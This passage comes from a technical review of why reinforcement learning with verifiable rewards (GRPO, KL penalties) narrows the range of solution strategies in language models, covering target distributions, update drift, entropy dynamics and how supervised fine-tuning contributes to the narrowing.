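Kruszewski and colleagues defend the filtered base model as the target because it is the closest to the base model of all the distributions that give only correct answers, and it keeps every solution the base model could find. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence used to approximate this target. Their method keeps the target but replaces reverse KL with a family of divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL.

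GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the target distribution. They argue that it is often concentrated on one mode by construction, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would produce a narrow policy. On the project page for the 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they call collapse "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". They propose adjusting the rewards so that the target gives all good answers the same probability.

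Both groups accept the same formula for the target, but they disagree partly about what counts as diverse. Kruszewski and colleagues measure diversity against the base model, so by their standard a target that keeps the base model's ratios between correct answers loses no diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a target that inherits a 999-to-1 ratio does not qualify. The difference matters in practice when the imbalance is large compared with the number of samples. In 64 draws, a strategy with a 10% share almost always appears at least once, while one with a 0.1% share has only about a 6% chance of appearing.

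The argument from unequal rewards is weaker for RLVR, because correct answers usually earn the same reward. The trained model still inherits the base model's imbalance among strategies, which can be large, since the base models Lee and colleagues studied used few approaches.

Switching the penalty to forward KL does not remove the imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the objective penalises KL(π_base ‖ π) instead, the optimum becomes

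β π_base(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their ratio is again the base model's. For the problem with strategies A and B, this target at β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.83, B 0.09 and wrong answers 0.08. Compared with the reverse-KL penalty, it allows far more errors and is no more balanced. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that reverse KL worked better. Its explanation is that forward KL probably keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

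This objection does not apply to the method of Kruszewski and colleagues, which uses forward KL to measure the trained model's distance to the target, whereas a forward-KL penalty measures its distance to the base model. Minimising forward KL to the target amounts to supervised training on answers drawn from the target. One way to approximate this is to sample from the base model, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune on the rest. A penalty on forward KL to the base model can't be interpreted this way, since GX-Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, its gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

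### When the model cannot represent the target

If a model can represent every possible distribution, the choice of divergence doesn't change the optimum, because both directions of KL are zero when the model matches the target and positive otherwise. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a target that has two peaks. A single bell curve, with only two adjustable parameters, fits one peak under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL. When every outcome has its own adjustable probability, both directions recover both peaks. The calculation in *CoDMD* also assumes a limited model, one that can reproduce only one mode.

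The dispute is therefore partly about how flexible language models are. GX-Chen and colleagues list them among the flexible distributions, while Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the problem to using the divergence "within a restricted parametric family". Neither group measured this flexibility. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), on training small models to imitate larger ones, says that the two directions of the divergence agree only with enough capacity and exact optimisation, and that these conditions rarely hold. A large model can probably come close to any distribution for a single prompt. But it uses the same parameters for every prompt, and it may not be able to distinguish problems that need different strategies.

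A restriction of this kind can make collapse optimal even when all correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model tries strategy A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A succeeds in 80% of attempts and B in 60%. The model then produces twice as many correct answers with A as with B. With β = 0.04, a fully flexible model would keep that ratio after training, using A two-thirds of the time and making almost no errors. Now suppose that training can change how often the model picks each strategy but not how well it carries them out. Each strategy then has a fixed average reward, 0.8 or 0.6, and the same derivation applies with strategies in place of answers. The gap of 0.2 multiplies the original 60:40 ratio by e^(0.2/0.04) = e⁵, so the optimum uses A about 220 times as often as B.

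Huang, Xu and Li (2026) proved a general result of this type in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define strategies as groups of answers that training updates strengthen or weaken together, and give each strategy a fixed reward. If the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best one. This holds for a KL penalty and for one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The result requires this gap, so it does not apply to a model that learns to carry out both strategies equally well.

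### Narrowing beyond the target

If all correct answers earn the same reward and the model is flexible enough, the training target is the base model with its incorrect answers filtered out, so it is exactly as varied as the base model's correct answers. Correct answers sampled from the base model are therefore fair samples from the target. Lee and colleagues measured a fall in approach coverage in their 3-billion-parameter model, so GRPO made that model narrower than the target.

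GX-Chen and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in a small experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, and the rest on 2. A strong enough preference for 1 in the base model could explain the runs that ended on 1, but not those that ended on 2, because with equal rewards the target still makes 1 more likely than 2.

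A penalised model can also stop far short of its target. Kruszewski and colleagues used a version of GRPO to train a theorem prover on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested it on 200 others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |

At β = 0.1, the target would be right at least about 99% of the time on any theorem that the base model proves in at least one of 256 attempts. Its pass@1 on the test set would therefore be around 86%, but the trained model reached only 61%. The comparison is rough because the model did not train on the test theorems, but it suggests that the penalty preserved coverage mostly by keeping the model close to where it started. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open how much of a divergence's effect comes from its optimum and how much from the course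 of training. They propose testing this by starting training near forward KL and gradually moving towards reverse KL. If the resulting model kept more diversity than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the course of training would matter.

If all correct modes earn the same reward and the model is flexible enough to match the target distribution, any narrowing beyond the base model's ratios must come from the training updates. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) derives such a case in a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each mode and no KL penalty. The correct mode that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability, even though every correct mode earns the same reward.

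## How training updates favour the strategy already ahead

Two strategies can solve a problem equally well and still get very different amounts of reinforcement, because training reinforces only the answers the model samples. Lochab and colleagues describe this feedback as a four-step cycle. Suppose a model solves a problem with strategy A in 30% of its answers and with strategy B in 10%, and gets the other 60% wrong. A group of eight rollouts then averages 2.4 answers that use A and 0.8 that use B. GRPO gives every correct rollout in the group the same advantage, so A gets three times as much total reinforcement as B. The update widens A's lead, and the next group contains even more of A. If B becomes rare enough, most groups contain no answer that uses it, and those groups give it no positive signal.

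A strategy with probability p is missing from a group of G rollouts with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Probability of the strategy | Missing from a group of 8 | Missing from a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

This last step can sometimes be reversed, so Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate it when they call it irreversible. A rare strategy can still turn up by luck, and it then gets the same advantage as any other correct answer. In groups of eight samples, a strategy with a 1% chance per sample turns up in about one group in 13 on average, and one with a 0.1% chance in about one in 125.

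In a simple model, each outcome has its own adjustable score, or *logit*, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. When B is missing from a group, its logit does not change, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within the group. A's logit rises, so B becomes less likely relative to A, but B's own probability can rise or fall. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a small change to one logit changes all the other probabilities by the same relative amount. Raising A's logit therefore lowers the probabilities of B and the wrong answers, while lowering the logit of a common wrong answer raises the probabilities of both A and B.

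Larger groups miss fewer strategies, but very small groups can also be fairly harmless, because many of them are all right or all wrong and yield no update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group of N rollouts updates the model without containing a given rare strategy:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N,

where μ is the probability of a correct answer and τ that of a correct answer using the rare strategy. The first term is the chance that the strategy is missing, and the other two remove the groups that are all right or all wrong. If half of the answers are correct and the rare strategy has a probability of 1%, this happens in 49% of groups of two, 92% of groups of eight, 72% of groups of 32 and 28% of groups of 128. In language models, Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO with eight rollouts had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 than with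 two, both on AIME 2025 problems and on a test of instruction-following.

Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a table of 128,000 outcomes, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct outcomes rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes many individual correct outcomes lost probability. They warn that the range of group sizes where this happens depends on the starting distribution and does not predict what happens in language models. Their measure also counts an outcome as retained if its probability is no lower than at the start, so one outcome can become far more probable than the rest without affecting the score.

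### How fast the lead grows

The natural measure of A's lead is the log-ratio, log(p_A / p_B). Lochab and colleagues proved that its expected change in one update is

η A⁺ K (p_A − p_B),

where η is the step size, K the number of rollouts and A⁺ the advantage of a correct rollout. The log-ratio grows whenever A is ahead, and it grows faster when the gap is wider.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar result without any sampling noise. Their model is a table of outcomes with rewards r and logits z, and its average reward is J = Σ p_k r_k. A change in z_i raises p_i and lowers all the other probabilities:

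∂p_k/∂z_i = p_k (1[i = k] − p_i),

where 1[i = k] is 1 if i and k are the same outcome and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i,

where a_i = r_i − J is the advantage of outcome i. Under *gradient flow*, the limit of very small steps, each logit changes at the rate of its gradient. The normalising constant cancels in a ratio of probabilities, so log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j, and

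d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If A and B are always correct and P is the total probability of correct answers, each has an advantage of 1 − P. The right-hand side is then (1 − P)(p_A − p_B), which has the same form as the result for GRPO.

The factor p can also favour a worse strategy for a while. Suppose a model tries A 60% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, and tries B 10% of the time and succeeds in 90% of them. The other 30% of the time it tries neither and always fails. The average reward is 0.39, so p × a is 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 for A and 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.051 for B. A's lead grows at first, although B is nearly twice as reliable. As the average reward rises towards 0.5, A's advantage disappears and B catches up, if training still samples it.

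A strategy can also have a head start just because there are more ways to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two endpoints that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy reached both endpoints early in GRPO training, but by the end nearly all samples went to the one with 35 paths, even with an entropy bonus.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

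Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm", but their equation supports a narrower claim.

They argue that the log-ratio grows linearly, so the ratio grows exponentially, but that would require a constant advantage. The advantage of a correct answer shrinks as the model improves, which slows the drift. In GRPO with large groups, this advantage is √((1 − P)/P), where P is the model's accuracy. It falls from 1.73 at 25% accuracy to 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%.

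A's lead can be calculated exactly for gradient flow. In the table below, the model starts with A at 30%, B at 20% and wrong answers at 50%, and both strategies always earn a reward of 1.

| Accuracy | A's share of correct answers, with one wrong outcome | A's share, with very many equally likely wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% | 88% |
| 99% | 83% | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 99.9% |

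Training can directly suppress a single wrong outcome. When the wrong answers are spread over many outcomes, each has too little probability for training to suppress it much, so accuracy rises mainly because training raises the logits of correct strategies, where A has the advantage. Language models can be wrong in many ways, so the right-hand column is probably closer to their situation.

In both cases A's share approaches 100% only as accuracy also approaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, 64 samples would almost certainly include B in the first case and would do so about half the time in the second. Training on the problem would also have nearly stopped by then, because 92% of groups of eight yield no update at that accuracy, by Bay and Yearick's formula for silent groups.

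Exact ties are another exception. If A and B have the same probability and the same reward, the drift is zero and does not separate them. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this but note that ties are unstable because random initialisation or sampling noise soon breaks them.

The claim about algorithms fails for the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution rather than the parameters. For a table of outcomes, it adds each outcome's advantage to its logit, without the factor p. The log-ratio of two answers then changes at the rate a_i − a_j = r_i − r_j. This rate is zero when the answers are equally rewarded, so their ratio stays the same throughout training. In the earlier example with unequal success rates, B would start catching up immediately.

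The objective is the same in both cases, so the drift comes from the update rule. The natural gradient is not a very practical remedy, however. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that developers rarely use it for language models because it takes too much computation.

A KL penalty changes the objective. With exact updates it also changes the end point of training, because the target distribution keeps the base model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues disagree, saying that the penalty only opposes collapse. If the ratio of A's probability to B's doubles from its base-model value, a β of 0.04 lowers A's effective reward by 0.028 relative to B's. This effect is weak, and A may get well ahead before it matters. Sinha and colleagues' remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by how often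 the outcome occurs, which cancels the factor p.

### Drift and chance

Sampling noise can separate strategies that the drift would leave tied. If two correct strategies each have a probability of 25%, a group of eight samples contains equal numbers of both only about 20% of the time. In most of the other groups, one strategy happens to be reinforced more, and the drift then amplifies its lead.

Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy environment with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, where they could measure every probability exactly. They trained a policy with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each.

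| Starting shares of the three correct outputs | Runs won by each output | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 1, 1 | not reported |
| 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 5, 0, 0 | 32% |
| 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 5, 0, 0 | 16% |

When the outputs started equally likely, one came to dominate in every run, but which one was arbitrary. When one output started ahead, it always came to dominate. An entropy of 32% of the maximum corresponds to roughly 90% of the probability on one output, and 16% to about 96%, so the collapse was severe but not complete after 300 steps. Total accuracy stayed high throughout.

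Lochab and colleagues compare this process to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The comparison captures early luck but leaves out the drift, because the expected share of each colour in a standard urn never changes. If chance alone decided the winner in the toy environment, an output with a 41% share would win 41% of the runs on average, and would win all five only about 1% of the time. Five seeds are few, but winning all five is hard to explain without systematic drift.

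Larger groups and smaller steps average out the noise, so they should make it less likely that a strategy will win by chance. But they do not remove the drift, which is present even in the exact gradient.

Training can narrow a model when sampling misses some correct answers, even if the update itself preserves the ratios between their probabilities. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, studied a simplified case in which training draws a single batch of answers from the base model, gives a reward of 1 to the correct answers in that batch and 0 to everything else, including correct answers the batch missed, and then finds the exact optimum with a KL penalty. They proved that correct answers with a higher base probability have a better chance of gaining probability, which they call *selection bias*. They also proved that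 if the batch contains every correct answer, each one gains in proportion to its base probability, which they call *reinforcement bias*.

Gai and colleagues blame both biases for the loss of diversity, but proportional gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged. In this model, diversity falls because batches miss some correct answers. If correct answers A and B start at 18% and 2%, a batch of eight samples misses B 85% of the time. The reward then raises only A's weight, and with β = 0.1 the ratio of A to B rises from 9:1 to about 200,000:1.

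### Likely tokens and falling entropy

The same feedback operates on single tokens, where it lowers the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Cui and colleagues use an approximation that holds for small updates:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz).

Here H is the entropy at one position in the text, Δz is the change in each token's logit, and the covariance is taken over the possible next tokens. Entropy falls if the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Under the ordinary policy gradient, Δz equals η p A, where A is now the token's advantage. Updates therefore reduce entropy when likely tokens have high advantages and increase it when unlikely tokens do.

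According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and raises it otherwise. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is about 0.45, so entropy falls only when the first token is rewarded. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise splits a sampled token's effect on entropy into its advantage and a factor that depends only on the token and its context. A negative advantage reverses the sign of the effect, so penalising an unlikely token also lowers entropy.

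Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole answer as one action. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve was similar to that of the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the answers the model favours are more often right. When measured per token, the covariance was far higher for a few tokens than for the rest. In the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

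They also found a regular relation between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The curve

R = −a e^H + b

fitted the runs closely, where R is accuracy on held-out problems and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. At zero entropy, it gives a ceiling of b − a.

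Cui and colleagues interpret this as a model trading entropy for reward, but they doubt that the relation is universal, since other groups had seen different patterns with other models or training data. Results from their own remedy, KL-Cov, also depart from the curve. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, and it kept entropy more than ten times as high as the plateau under plain GRPO. The fitted curve implies that this should have lowered accuracy, but the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. The curve is therefore better read as a description of ordinary training runs, in which entropy falls while accuracy rises, than as a fixed trade-off between the two. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions whether entropy directly affects performance, since some researchers have improved models by preserving entropy and others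 by minimising it.

Later tests support the covariance formula better than the fitted curve. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, with one run each. Excluding failed runs, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. But the methods' final entropies did not predict how they ranked on accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems.

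*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between covariance and the change in entropy, but it probably tested a weaker form of the theory. Yu and colleagues start from the formula with changes in logits, while *Revisiting Entropy* replaces those changes with advantages. This assumes plain gradient descent, and the paper suggests that the mismatch arises because a different optimiser is used in practice.

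The clipping rule affects entropy separately. If rewards are random, a token's advantage has no systematic link to its probability, so their covariance should average zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that entropy still changed under random rewards, in a direction that depended on the clipping limits. The upper limit lowers entropy. This fits Cui and colleagues' observation that raising the upper limit lets more unlikely tokens with positive advantages contribute to the update.

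A model can also lose entropy by making fewer mistakes, since token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones in all 12 of Yu and colleagues' trained models. They therefore grouped the correct solutions by strategy, and found that the effective number of strategies fell in every trained model for which they could report it. They did not measure how much of the covariance came from choices of strategy and how much from choices of wording, so the link between the token-level mechanism and the loss of strategies remains indirect.

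### From tables to neural networks

The results of Sinha and colleagues, Lochab and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues all rely on a table in which every outcome or token has its own logit. But in a neural network, updating one answer changes parameters the model uses for every other answer. Reinforcing A can make B more likely if the two share steps, or less likely if they compete at the same point in the text. The table is a reasonable approximation where two strategies diverge at a single token, because the model has a separate logit for each option there.

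Real training also visits each problem far less often than the toy environment, which made 300 updates on one problem. In their language-model experiments, Lochab and colleagues went through 10,000 problems twice with eight rollouts each time, so each problem had 16 rollouts. A strategy with a 1% share on a problem had only a 15% chance of appearing at least once. The cycle can hardly finish on one problem in two visits, so most of the narrowing must come from updates on other problems.

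This sharing probably protects strategies that are useful on many problems. A batch in those experiments contained 64 problems and 512 rollouts, so a strategy that the model used 1% of the time on every problem would appear in more than 99% of batches. A strategy that works on only a few problems lacks this protection, because its successes are rare and each update on other problems can make the model less likely to try it.

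A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues supports the idea that problems interfere with each other. Each maze had only one correct sequence of moves, so correct strategies for the same maze could not compete, yet training could still lower pass@k. The number-choosing experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues used only one prompt, so there were no other problems to interfere. The favoured number won most runs but not all, as drift combined with chance would produce.

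## Which strategies survive, and the part played by earlier training

How much reinforcement learning raises or lowers a strategy's probability depends largely on how often the model tries the strategy and how often it works. The model starts with rates set by its earlier training, which may already have narrowed its range of strategies.

### Which pretraining format wins

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small language models from scratch, so they knew everything in the pretraining data. The data included collections of worked mathematics problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are computer programs in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions and tracked the format of the answers. Software can count formats without a judge, but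 a change of format is not always a change of strategy, because a program and a paragraph can carry out the same calculation.

Most runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that estimates advantages with a second network instead of comparing answers within a group. A model with 150 million parameters that had been trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the questions. Its pass@1 rose most during this switch, and its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. With a KL coefficient ten times as high, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, pass@64 held steady and pass@1 ended about as high. GRPO also converged on one format, though less smoothly. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the original model on its own correct answers, shifted only mildly towards one format but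 gave lower accuracy than PPO.

The model usually converged on the format in which it was most accurate before reinforcement learning, even when another format was more common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but converged on TinyGSM. This fits the drift equation, since a large enough advantage can outweigh a lower probability. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower overall accuracy, even though the initial shares were similar and the TinyGSM answers were still more accurate.

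Model size mattered too. A billion-parameter model trained on the same three collections converged on ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. In a table of outcomes with fixed rewards, a strategy that is both rarer and less accurate than the best one falls further behind it, barring chance. The larger model probably got better at solving problems in ordinary language as it trained, which such a table leaves out. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language, whereas small ones may rely on simpler code.

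Reinforcement learning can also strengthen rare choices in chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained language models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. One possible reason is that a hard puzzle has no common correct move, so all the reward goes to the rare one when the model samples it.

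### Sending each problem to the better strategy

Training does not have to make a model use one strategy for every problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model two strategies for a puzzle in arithmetic modulo 11, where results wrap round after 10. Each prompt replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model cannot rely on arithmetic it has already learned.

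In an *evaluation* problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and must find the result. Suppose it starts at 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4, working modulo 11. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order and gets 10, 9 and 3. Backward reasoning calls the result x and undoes the steps from last to first, which gives 3x − 13 = 7 and again x = 3. In an *inversion* problem, the model gets the result and the steps and must find the starting number. Backward reasoning can then undo the steps directly, while forward reasoning has to carry an unknown through every step and solve an equation at the end.

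The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on an even mixture, using problems with two to five steps. They then trained all three with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives pass@1 on the longer problems.

| Strategies taught | Evaluation, before GRPO | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before GRPO | Inversion, after |
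|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% overall and the backward-only model at about 50%, because neither improved on the type of problem its strategy handles badly. Neither discovered the other strategy, although doing so would have roughly doubled the reward. The model that could use both strategies picked between them at random after fine-tuning, but within about 40 steps of GRPO it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this *strategy selection*.

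The researchers distinguish strategy selection from *strategy improvement*, in which the model gets better at carrying out a strategy it already uses, as when the backward-only model rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Improvement took longer than selection and needed harder training problems. When the researchers ran GRPO on problems with only two to five steps, the single-strategy models got slightly worse on the longer problems, while the model with both strategies rose from 47% to 60% overall.

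After selection, the model uses essentially one strategy on each problem, so counting strategies per problem would show a loss of variety. The loss is harmless here because the discarded strategy was the worse one for that problem, and the model still uses it where it works. The wording of the prompt also shows which type of problem it is. In the earlier example with strategies A, B and C, however, the two problems looked alike, so making A more likely on one made C less likely on the other. Whether concentration helps or harms therefore depends on whether the model can tell which strategy a problem needs.

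Counting strategies over a whole dataset can mislead in the same way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90% evaluation problems in the GRPO data. The share of forward reasoning rose to match the share of evaluation problems, which could be mistaken for collapse, but the model was nearly perfect overall. It is better to check whether a strategy still appears on the problems that need it.

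A model that starts with both strategies can still fail to learn which one each problem needs. At the usual learning rate, the model with both strategies ended training with an average reward of 96–98%, whatever the group size and KL coefficient. At five times that rate, three of four settings ended at 51–54%, about the level of a model with one strategy. The larger updates may have made one strategy dominant by chance before the model learned to tell the problems apart. Another possible explanation is that training was generally unstable at the higher rate, since one backward-only run fell to 14%.

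The results probably differ from those in *Echo Chamber* because the problems are different. GSM8K questions are fairly uniform, and any of the formats can express a solution, so a single format can be the best choice for nearly every question. In the modular arithmetic puzzle, each strategy is much better on half of the problems.

### Narrowing during supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can select only from the strategies the model still samples, and supervised fine-tuning may already have made some of them rare. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to rephrased GSM8K and MATH questions. Pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The researchers also drew 100 solutions per GSM8K question from Gemma at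 successive points in training and found fewer and fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic operations.

Dang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the example solutions, so the model can become far more certain than its accuracy justifies. Questions then split into those it nearly always gets right and those it nearly always gets wrong. For k of at least 2, they derive the bound

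average pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(k/2),

where b is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success probability across questions. The bound falls as v rises, even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose one model solves every question half the time, and another solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their pass@4 is 0.94 and 0.67. The bound gives 0.94 and 0.83.

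To find out whether reinforcement learning could undo the damage, they analysed a *bandit*, a choice among a fixed set of options with fixed rewards. Several good options earn a reward of 1 and one bad option earns 0. They studied GRPO and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which raises the probability of each sampled option in proportion to its reward. They proved that without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both algorithms end up putting all the probability on one good option. They also proved that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good options end up with the same relative probabilities they had at the start.

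The second theorem agrees with the target distribution derived earlier. So if fine-tuning has shifted the probabilities of two equally good strategies from 60:40 to 95:5, a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model preserves the 95:5 split and cannot restore the lost variety.

The proof of the first theorem has a gap. It requires the average odds of every other option against the leader to shrink at each update. This is false at an exact tie, because equal random moves up and down in the log-odds raise the average odds. For example, moves of 0.1 either way turn odds of 1 into 1.105 or 0.905, which average 1.005. Lochab and colleagues still observed collapse in their toy runs with GRPO, including those that started from an even split.

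### Averaging early and late weights

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to average the parameters of two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points of fine-tuning:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late.

In the main experiments, the early checkpoint comes from the end of the first pass through the data. It has a higher pass@k than the late checkpoint but a lower pass@1. On GSM8K, the averaged Gemma model had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late checkpoint, and both scores kept rising as the late checkpoint trained for longer. On MATH500, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when the researchers drew many answers and selected one. The ordinary checkpoints did not reach the same pass@k, even at sampling temperatures as high as 1.6.

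GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less training data when starting from the averaged model than from either the final checkpoint or an early one. One would expect this if rare correct strategies survive the averaging.

The problem was milder in a larger model. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 114,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, pass@k on AIME24 still grew, but more slowly. Averaging still improved both pass@1 and pass@k, though AIME24 has only 30 problems.

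### How much the supervised data matter

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of diversity in at least one full training pipeline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 after each training stage, using the average embedding distance between 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version learns from long reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader set of sources. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

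| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

The Instruct version starts its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss of diversity is a partial recovery. Broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Supervised training can therefore restore some of a model's diversity, which reinforcement learning could not do in the bandit.

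These averages understate the role of reinforcement learning in mathematics. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct version removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity. Some of the total loss came from removing incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs on the mathematics tasks, 57–64% of the drop remained. They deleted the reasoning before measuring diversity, so their figures describe the final responses and may miss differences in how the model reached them.

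In the same study, models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model kept 93% of its diversity. But their GSM8K accuracy was only 50–61%, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. They may have stayed diverse mainly because training changed them so little.

Supervised fine-tuning can also add strategies. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, drew 256 solutions per competition problem and grouped similar ones. Models fine-tuned on the reasoning of a strong teacher had more groups of correct solutions than the pretrained models, while reinforcement learning reduced the number of both correct and incorrect groups. The grouping relies on overlapping strings of characters, so it partly measures wording. A model that solves more problems also has more correct solutions to group, which favours the fine-tuned models.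 Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy, so the drop in correct groups is harder to attribute to a change in accuracy.

The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on what the examples add. Examples from a strong teacher can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solved before, whereas repeated training on similar solutions to problems it can already solve mostly narrows the range of strategies it tries. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by adding exploratory behaviours to the supervised data before reinforcement learning.

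### Search agents that kept their variety

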